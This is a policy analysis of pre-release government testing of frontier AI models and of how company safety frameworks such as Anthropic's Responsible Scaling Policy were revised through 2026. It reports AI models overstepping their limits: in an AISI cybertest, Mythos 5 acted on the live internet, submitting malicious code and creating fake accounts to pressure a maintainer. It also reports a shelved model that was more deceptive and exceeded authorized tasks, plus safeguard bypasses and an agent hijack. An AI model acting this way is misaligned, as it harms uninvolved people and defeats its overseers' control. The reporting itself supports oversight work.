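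The two sides also have to agree on which safeguards stay on during testing. Developers train commercial models to refuse dangerous requests, and usually add separate filters that block some questions and answers. If a model refuses a tester's request to plan a cyberattack, the tester learns that the safeguards worked on that request, but not whether the model could have planned the attack. That ability matters because users often find ways around safeguards, and a thief who copied the model could remove them. NIST says developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, but doesn't say how often they decline. AISI's practice is similar. Its *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes tests with some safety filters disabled and access to the open internet.

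Evaluators from other parts of the US government may join CAISI's staff in testing models, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of national security specialists. They bring expertise that a small institute lacks. For example, a weapons specialist can judge whether a model's instructions would work. Their involvement also means that more people learn about a product before the company announces it.

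The developer and the government receive the results, and the public sees only what one of them decides to release. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. That figure is the best public measure of American testing, but it appears to include evaluations done after a model's release. Without a list of the models that developers finished over the same period, outsiders also can't tell what share of them CAISI tested.

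If CAISI finds a week before launch that a model's cybersecurity safeguards fail, it can tell the company and object to the release, but it cannot block it. The company may fix the problem, postpone the launch or go ahead anyway. NIST describes the product improvements that follow from testing as voluntary. CAISI could also take its concern to other government officials with stronger powers, such as export controls, but testing agreements do not provide those powers.

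### Early promises and joint tests

Britain's arrangement began with the Bletchley Park promises, which three of the four developers had yet to keep by late April 2024. They gave Politico mostly practical reasons. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy a separate tester in every jurisdiction and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

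Commercial haste does not explain this first failure well. The developers were earning a small fraction of what they earn now, and AISI was still hiring staff and working out its methods. Anthropic later gave AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it that June, and AISI shared the results with the US institute, which also suggests that the problem was partly procedural. Clegg's objection was harder to resolve, because practice makes testing quicker but does not remove a company's preference for dealing with one government. The same question of who tests first returned in a more serious form in 2026.

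The fullest public accounts of government testing date from the end of 2024. The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release for skills in biology, cyberattacks and software development. They also tested Claude's safeguards, and the American team got around the built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly known techniques. The institutes cautioned that they had limited time and resources. They published their findings on Claude in November, about four weeks after Anthropic released the model, too late to help customers decide whether to adopt it at launch.

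These reports show that two competing developers were willing to undergo fairly thorough tests and allow unflattering results to be published, but they do not show that the tests affected either launch.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

*Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) notes that Google had given AISI earlier Gemini models. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public before giving it to AISI. The table draws on that article, on *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), and on *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by PauseAI, the campaign group that published the lawmakers' letter.

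| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google lets anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental free of charge and publishes no safety results |
| 2 April | Google tells Fortune that it tested the model before release and that a model card is coming |
| 3 April | Google's head of product for Gemini says there is no model card because the release is experimental |
| 9 April | Fortune reports that Google has not answered whether the British or American institute tested the model |
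| 16 April | Google releases a "preview" version with a six-page model card that mentions no outside testing |
| 28 April | Google adds a mention of outside testers to the card without naming them |
| Late June | Google publishes a longer report |
| 29 August | Sixty British parliamentarians accuse Google of breaking its safety pledges |

Google answered the question about AISI only in August, when it told *Time* magazine that it had shared the model with the institute after the 25 March release. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as private testers. The public could therefore use what was arguably the most capable model available for some time before the institute that was supposed to examine such models in advance received it.

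In their letter, the parliamentarians called Google's conduct a "troubling breach of trust with governments and the public." Google replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was meeting its public commitments. It said its models undergo rigorous checks, including by AISI, and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. This is consistent with what Google told *Time*, since AISI did eventually test the model, but it does not address the complaint about timing.

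Much of the dispute depends on what counts as deployment. Google called the March version experimental, and in May it still described a final version as forthcoming. If deployment means releasing the final version, AISI may have had the model beforehand. The letter asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, which is the better definition for preventing harm. An experimental label may discourage businesses from building products on the model, but it doesn't stop anyone from asking the model for help with a weapon. The signatories also wanted Google to publish safety reports on a fixed schedule and to name each government agency and outside tester, with exact dates, which would have let anyone check whether AISI got the model in time.

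Some experts blamed commercial haste. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure to be first had grown, and Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology said companies that missed their own commitments were releasing models too quickly. The timing fits this explanation, since Google was promoting Gemini 2.5 Pro as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", and such a lead can disappear within weeks.

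But political pressure on companies had also eased. The Trump administration had rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, and Vice President Vance had told a summit in Paris that growth should come before safety. A company that skipped a test in March 2025 had less reason to fear an official response than a year earlier. The commitments were loose as well. In Seoul, Google had pledged to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", and it had no announced agreement with the American institute until 2026.

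Haste probably explains the late testing and the late model card better than it explains Google's silence. Google could have told a reporter in one sentence whether AISI had the model, without causing any delay. It also knew the process, having already given AISI access to earlier models. It seems more likely that Google was reluctant to disclose an embarrassing fact, or perhaps had a general policy of not discussing government testing.

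The British government did not publicly press Google on this. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked ministers how they assessed Google's compliance. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) reproduces the reply from the minister Feryal Clark, who said the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and welcomed Google's recently published safety framework. Clark did not say whether Google had complied in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

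### How long testers get and what they can see

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its models from months to days. Testers had about six months with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3 before its planned launch. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The report covered OpenAI's own staff and private groups as well as any government testers, so it is evidence about the company's general testing schedule, not specifically its agreements with AISI or the US institute.

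OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests, and that it balanced speed with thoroughness. This is partly plausible, since a program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight and testers can reuse their methods from one model to the next. Automation helps less with the sort of problem that took two months to find in GPT-4, where the testers did not know in advance what to look for. The Financial Times also reported that testers often worked on earlier checkpoints, which OpenAI said were basically identical to the released models.

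The evidence for a commercial motive is more direct here than in Google's case. A person testing o3 told the newspaper that OpenAI wanted the model out faster because there was more demand for it, and that testing had been more thorough when the technology mattered less. This is only one anonymous person's view, but that person was involved in the testing. A long test would also be expensive. On the earlier rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra, each week of delay would have cost OpenAI about $115 million in 2026, so a six-month test would have cost around $3 billion. Six months is also about twice the usual gap between major releases, so by the end of the test the model would no longer have been the company's newest.

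GPT-4's six months of testing isn't a fair standard for every model. A few weeks might be enough when a new release modestly revises a model that testers already know. The reports of less than a week are more worrying, because that leaves almost no time to follow up a surprising result, let alone for the developer to fix a problem and the testers to check the fix.

Outside evaluators' accounts suggest that access has varied from launch to launch. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, said it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and with simple tools, and that more effort would probably have brought out stronger performance. For GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI gave METR several weeks, access to the model's written reasoning and background information about the model. This was deeper access than METR had described for o3 four months earlier,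 and it came while OpenAI's revenue was growing quickly. As a condition of the access, however, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published.

Government testers also got deep access for some kinds of work in 2025. That September, OpenAI and Anthropic each described months of joint work with CAISI and AISI. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with a trick for hijacking the agent, the flaws let an attacker take over the computer session in about half of attempts. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic let the institutes examine prototypes of its filters and versions of its models that lacked the filters. It redesigned part of its system after they found a method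 that defeated the filters across many kinds of request.

In these cases testing changed the products, so it was not purely ceremonial. But the accounts come from the companies, which had every reason to choose successes. Developers would also want to make these changes anyway, since a flaw that lets strangers take over customers' computers hurts their business. Neither company described postponing a launch or withdrawing a product because a government tester objected. The cases are good evidence that developers value free expert help, but little evidence of how they would respond to a finding that cost them a month of sales.

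### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, which it released for general use, but with looser safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Only vetted users can get Mythos 5.1 directly. AISI's staff could presumably have used Fable 5.1 as ordinary customers from the day it went on sale, but they lost the chance to test before launch and to use the version that would have shown what the model could do in biology and cybersecurity.

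Anthropic announced that only a set of US organizations could use Mythos 5.1 for the time being, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more US and foreign partners. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that the company did not explain why it had left out AISI in particular. The Cabinet Office said that AISI continued to collaborate closely with Anthropic. However, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that officials in Whitehall and at the institute were privately concerned, and *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes fears that American developers were becoming protectionist.

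A likelier explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, while Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit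 a model.

The official's account does not fit all the facts neatly. AISI tested OpenAI's Astra in the week of its release at the start of September, although OpenAI rated that model's cybersecurity capability as critical. The US government may have already finished reviewing Astra, or it may have applied its policy unevenly. The timing of its request is also uncertain. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, says the request came in September and prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic launched the model on 1 September, so either the request came earlier or the company was already restricting the model for some other reason.

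One possible reason is a security failure at AISI. On 28 July the institute noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cybersecurity test. It had run one challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an AI agent had taken unauthorized action on the live internet against real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Mythos 5, which AISI had tested in 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) later concluded that the incident had caused no real-world harm.

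AISI's last test had escaped onto the internet five weeks earlier, so a developer could reasonably have hesitated to give the institute the next model in the series with its safeguards loosened. A less flattering possibility is that Anthropic resented the publicity. No public statement links the incident to the exclusion, and OpenAI let AISI test Astra a month after the incident, which suggests that at least one other developer still trusted the institute. The incident shows that access without safeguards carries risks beyond lost sales and leaked secrets. If testers remove a model's restraints and connect it to the internet, their security becomes a legitimate concern for the developer and for everyone else online.

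Commercial pressure to launch quickly does not explain this case well. Anthropic was competing closely with OpenAI and had a reason to hurry, but haste would not explain why AISI still had no access weeks after the launch, or why Anthropic gave the model to American organizations in the meantime. The White House request explains both, as does Anthropic's dependence on the US government, which had stopped it from giving foreigners its previous generation of models that summer. Money may still have influenced the decision indirectly, because a company with tens of billions of dollars in annual sales has a lot to lose from another export ban.

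The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position. Butcher credits lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and says the change restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Accounts differ on how much choice the companies had. Butcher writes that the White House had ordered them to stop sharing models, while Reuters describes a request in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). If it was a request, Anthropic could in principle have refused and given AISI the model anyway, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have challenged it.

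Anthropic and AISI kept cooperating after the dispute. On 23 October they published separate analyses of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did in July. AISI said it had since strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its tests, and Anthropic noted that the institute no longer allows internet access by default in its cybersecurity work. The October reversal lets American developers share models with AISI again but does not require them to. The US administration could also make the same request before any future launch.

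## Company safety frameworks and the terms that let them be weakened

AISI and CAISI cannot block a release, so what happens after a bad test result depends mostly on the developer's own safety framework. The company writes the framework, judges whether it has complied and can change the terms. Anthropic's RSP went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, which makes it the best available record of how such terms change as a company grows.

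### How an if-then commitment works

Most safety frameworks consist of if-then commitments, in which a company promises to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold, such as being able to give someone with an undergraduate science degree significant help with a biological weapon. The safeguards might include filters that block dangerous requests, and security that keeps criminals from stealing the model's weights, the parameters it learned in training. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company holds back the release, and under a strict framework it also stops training anything more capable.

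Test results seldom show clearly that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic has applied the stricter safeguards once it can no longer rule this out, as it did for some models in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) says the commitment led it to build better filters against requests related to chemical and biological weapons, and considers the burden reasonable.

An if-then commitment postpones expensive measures until a model is dangerous enough to need them. That is sensible, but it means a company may have to keep its promise when doing so costs much more than it would have when the company made it. If a new model would add 10% to revenue, a three-month pause would have cost Anthropic about $2.5 million at its September 2023 run rate and would cost about $2 billion at its October 2026 run rate.

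A company can weaken its safety framework by raising the threshold, relaxing the safeguards or dropping the commitment to pause. Anthropic has done all three, but it has also tightened its policy in some ways.

### The pause pledge from 2023 to 2025

The first RSP used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels for pathogens. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic (2023) committed to pause training or delay new models whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. It expected the ASL-3 measures to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might matter within a year or two.

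Anthropic also would not treat rivals' language models as part of the background when it measured a model's risk, because another company's dangerous model did not make Anthropic's acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI, that the policy's one exception for competitors was for an "extreme emergency". Ordinary commercial rivalry fell far short of this standard, which required a clearly bad actor to be developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI to be useful in preventing it.

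Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the pause but added alternatives. If the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve quicker measures that gave the same level of assurance. If none were available, the company would withdraw the model from customers or, for a security problem, delete its weights. It would also pause the training of equally capable models until it met the security standard. Anthropic thought it would rarely have to take these stronger steps.

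Anthropic also widened its exception for competitors, which had previously required an imminent catastrophe. Under version 2, the company could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It said it would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

Some revisions made the policy easier to meet at about the time Anthropic had trouble meeting it. In 2024 the company finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and version 2.0 extended the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) discloses this lapse on its policy page and says the longer interval prevents rushed testing. Version 2.2 took effect in May 2025, the same month Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards. It narrowed the security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated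 insiders. Anthropic reasoned that someone seeking a biological weapon was more likely to get around a released model's safeguards than to steal the model. Both explanations are plausible, but a policy is weaker than its text suggests if the company that wrote it can revise it at such moments.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still began by describing itself as the company's public promise not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until adequate safeguards were in place.

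### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026, after its revenue had grown roughly a hundredfold since the first version.

| Subject | Version 2 (2024–2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Restrict the model and pause training of comparable ones | No general pause; delay only in two scenarios that depend on competitors |
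| Model that helps people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards, whatever competitors do |
| Model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | ASL-3 security and a written case that misalignment risks are acceptable | Threshold removed |
| Model that dramatically speeds up AI progress | Security against theft by states, as a minimum | Company works toward published goals; security against states becomes a recommendation |
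| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Included | Removed |
| Public reporting | Material on each model's capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. It recommends that developers of models that could dramatically accelerate AI research be able to make a strong argument that even a government-backed team could not steal and misuse the models. Anthropic thinks this would probably take Security Level 4, a standard from the research organization RAND meant to stop theft by states. Anthropic had set itself a similar requirement in version 2 of the policy.

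Anthropic's commitments that stayed binding are more modest. It must maintain its ASL-3 safeguards, report on whether its models could sabotage the company's work, keep a Responsible Scaling Officer and let staff report violations anonymously. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe.

Unlike system cards, the new Risk Reports have to assess overall risk and explain why the company went ahead. They also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic has to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose most of the directors, must both approve the report.

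The Roadmap lists safety goals with target dates, which Anthropic describes as public goals and not hard commitments. For one of these goals, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters. The system was meant to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty program combined.

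An appendix on competitors contains what remains of Anthropic's promise to delay, which covers "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival is close, it promises to delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument and it cannot yet do the same. If only one rival adopts a better safeguard, and Anthropic could copy it at a similar cost, the company promises a significant effort to catch up but not a delay.

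Neither promise to delay applies when several developers are close together and one of them is careless. Yet Anthropic would be under the most pressure to hurry in that situation, which resembles the market of late 2026. In November of that year, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

### Revisions since February 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026, tightening some parts and loosening others. Version 3.1, in April, stated explicitly that the company may pause even when the policy does not require it. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report and required the Trust to approve the reviewers.

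Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Previously a model reached it by giving significant help to a capable team. Now the model must be able to replace the scarce experts such a team would otherwise have to recruit, which seems a higher bar. But the weapon now only has to threaten harm on the scale of COVID-19, whereas the older wording required far more.

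Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reduced the number of employees entitled to see unredacted Risk Reports. Previously all staff with regular clearance could read them, and now the company must share them with at least 200 people. Anthropic cites its growth and the sensitivity of some material as reasons. The change matters because the policy relies on staff to object if the public version is misleading. The same revision requires the company to disclose when it removes something from a public report.

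### How other developers treat their rivals' safeguards

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

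The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is less specific. It presents some measures as recommendations for the industry, on the grounds that they would do society little good if only one company took them. Whether Google itself adopts the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Anthropic reached a similar position a year later.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, includes a comparison with other models in its risk threshold. A model reaches the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival had already released an open-weight model that offered the same help, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable the scenario and release it without invoking an exception.

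OpenAI's clause would be the easiest for outsiders to monitor, because the company must announce when it uses the clause. A change in Google's position could go unnoticed. Anthropic's clause now works in the opposite direction from OpenAI's. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals had weaker ones, and it now starts from weaker safeguards that it will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

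The companies also differ in who can change their frameworks. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews changes and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee can overrule that decision. Google DeepMind reviews its framework regularly and has internal councils that approve the response when a model nears a threshold. Anthropic's trust comes closest to an independent check because its members have no financial stake in the company, but the policy gives it only a consulting role in revisions. Who can rewrite a framework matters more now that some laws require companies to publish one and follow it.

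### The dispute over the dropped pledge

Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 is that one company cannot make the industry safe by pausing. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. This is the assurance problem that Askell and colleagues described in 2019, with Anthropic declining to cooperate alone. But Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the pledge in anticipation of a conflict, explaining that it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels.

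Anthropic also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial finished. Because the thresholds were so unclear, they did little to persuade governments or other companies to act.

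Some of the later safeguards may also have been unachievable. RAND considers its highest security level, meant to withstand the most capable government hackers, currently impossible to achieve without help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined the later ASLs to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

Another argument is that these commitments can discourage honesty. If a company must spend heavily or stop work once it declares that a model has crossed a threshold, it has a reason not to declare it. Uncertain evidence makes the declaration easier to avoid. On the figures used above, a three-month pause now costs $2 billion, so an executive who sees a 50% chance that the model has crossed the threshold has a strong motive to ask for more tests.

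Critics object that Anthropic had presented the pledge as binding, and the company's own statements provide good evidence that it had. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic said it was adopting the RSP unilaterally and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of the policy, has described the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause as that version's biggest change. Anyone who chose to work for Anthropic, or argued against regulation, because of the pledge could reasonably feel misled.

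Williams and Freund reply that the commitment was always conditional, because of the exception for competitors. That describes version 2 fairly but is generous to version 1, whose exception no ordinary competitor could have triggered. They accept that many people thought the pledge was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

Their view of version 3.0 is mixed. They disliked it at first but came to like it more as they studied it, mainly because of the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they would rather the company openly drop the pledge than leave in place a promise it would not keep. They still think dropping it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, while a long report that admits to high risk will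 not.

Williams and Freund also worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more open in return. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of spending on safety, or required the board's consent before releasing models above a certain capability. Neither step would have depended on competitors, so the collective action problem does not easily explain why Anthropic didn't take them.

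### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

The threshold for automated research in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is met if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Zinner (2026) found in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic declared this threshold met in a securities filing on 10 November. The company based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

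For months, the evidence had left it unclear whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The company's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, reviewed the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

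Anthropic could have waited for clearer data, so its declaration supports the claim that a company is more candid when it has less to lose from candor. But Anthropic may also have been responding to securities law, since it was nine days from selling shares to the public and omitting an important fact from the prospectus could have exposed it to lawsuits. Outsiders cannot properly check the decision because Anthropic has redacted forecasts they would need to judge it.

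The declaration also shows what Anthropic gained by changing the policy. Version 2.2 had a similar threshold, for a dramatic acceleration in AI development, and crossing it would have required at least enough security to prevent theft by states. Without that security, Anthropic would probably have had to stop training more capable models. Under version 3.4, it has to work on ambitious security projects, keep and analyze records of all its critical development work, test its models' alignment, and publish the results for outside review. These are substantial tasks, but Anthropic can keep training while it does them.

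Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The main reasons for the delay were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Version 2 would have called for a pause on much the same grounds, but Anthropic now chose whether to stop and for how long.

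### Costs that companies have accepted

Developers have held back models several times in 2026. How much this reveals about their commitment depends on what they gave up and who would have been harmed. A company has an ordinary business reason to fix a flaw that would annoy its customers. That reason is weaker when the harm would fall on people who aren't its customers, though the company would still fear lawsuits and regulation.

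The most conspicuous restriction of the year, Anthropic's limit on access to Mythos, came from management's judgment and not from an if-then commitment. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts that the company revealed the model in April but kept it from the public, partly because it was extremely good at getting around cybersecurity defenses. Only a small number of vetted organizations had access, according to Channels TV. The RSP did not require this. Version 3.0 has no threshold for cyberattacks, and version 2 only listed them for further study.

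The restriction lasted about two months, until Anthropic released a model of the same class in June. If Mythos would have added 10% to a $47 billion revenue run rate, the delay cost nearly $800 million. The true figure was probably lower, since the vetted organizations could still become paying customers and Anthropic may not have had the computing power to serve everyone. Its revenue was growing very quickly anyway.

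Self-interest explains much of this decision. A major attack carried out with Mythos could have led to lawsuits and a strict law, and announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell is good advertising. Still, Anthropic could have had most of the publicity with a shorter wait. It also kept restricting the least guarded version after the novelty had worn off, and in September only vetted users could get Mythos 5.1. Customers pushed back on the safeguards, and within days of the June release Anthropic changed course after criticism that it was quietly downgrading certain requests.

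In August Anthropic said it did not plan to release a stronger internal model, which it called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) adds that the company was not slowing development broadly. A developer that withholds a model from customers loses sales but can still use the model in its own research, so it sacrifices less than it would by pausing training.

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra came closer to a direct conflict between a launch date and a test result. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had dropped the model's planned October release (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users authorized.

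OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November instead, so it lost about a month. By the earlier rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra, delaying a major model by four weeks costs about $460 million. GPT-6.1 was probably a smaller step, so the direct cost was probably lower. The indirect cost may have been greater than the direct one, because OpenAI's revenue then stayed flat for two months while Anthropic's grew. OpenAI could not have known in September that this would happen, so the episode does not show how it would treat a similar result during a slump.

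Self-interest almost entirely explains OpenAI's decision. Businesses use these models as agents with access to their files and accounts, and an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions is a defective product. Still, the decision shows that alignment tests can stop a launch at OpenAI, and the public record doesn't show this for any test by a government institute. A model that served customers well but was dangerous to everyone else would be a better test of OpenAI's commitment.

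Moonshot, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, gave up some of a model's hacking ability by removing cyberattack material from its training, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Removing training material is one of the few safeguards that can last in an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can remove its filters. A skilled user might still be able to train the missing skills back in.

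The commercial cost seems to have been small. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading open-weight model on an independent index in early December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Few customers buy a general-purpose model for its hacking skills, and Moonshot had reasons to avoid trouble with both the Chinese and American governments. The restraint was also only partial, because Moonshot still released a far more capable hacking tool than its previous model, which had scored 33% on the same test. But the danger would have fallen mostly on people who were not Moonshot's customers, so this small sacrifice is at least of the informative kind.

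Staff can also give a company a reason to be cautious. In 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking for a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that some in the industry saw recent training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic as a direct result. It describes the two companies as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lose customers. Amodei welcomes this kind of competition in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies then usually take more interest in the practice.

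Not every pause increases oversight. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that, after three incidents, Anthropic also suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models. The company announced the suspension on 1 September, the day it launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. The suspension may be part of the reason AISI did not receive the model.

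The six-week training delay is the largest of these sacrifices in competitive terms. It would cost Anthropic about $930 million if it postponed the model's release by the full six weeks and the model would add 10% to revenue. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety and security work. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time, but far from all of it.

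Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It is also trying out a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

A company lobbying for rules on its competitors has an interest in appearing to follow them already, and better security protects Anthropic's most valuable asset. These motives could explain a delay, but they do not obviously require one of six weeks. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not. Pretraining is now due to begin in January 2027, and Amodei has said Anthropic will postpone it again if the security and alignment work needs more time.

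## Public disclosure and the record on kept pledges

Outsiders know whether a developer follows its safety framework mostly from documents the developer chose to publish. Companies promised governments some of those documents in 2023 and 2024, and researchers have since looked for them. The most embarrassing disclosures of 2026, about accidents during testing, went beyond what companies had promised to tell the public.

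### What companies promised to publish

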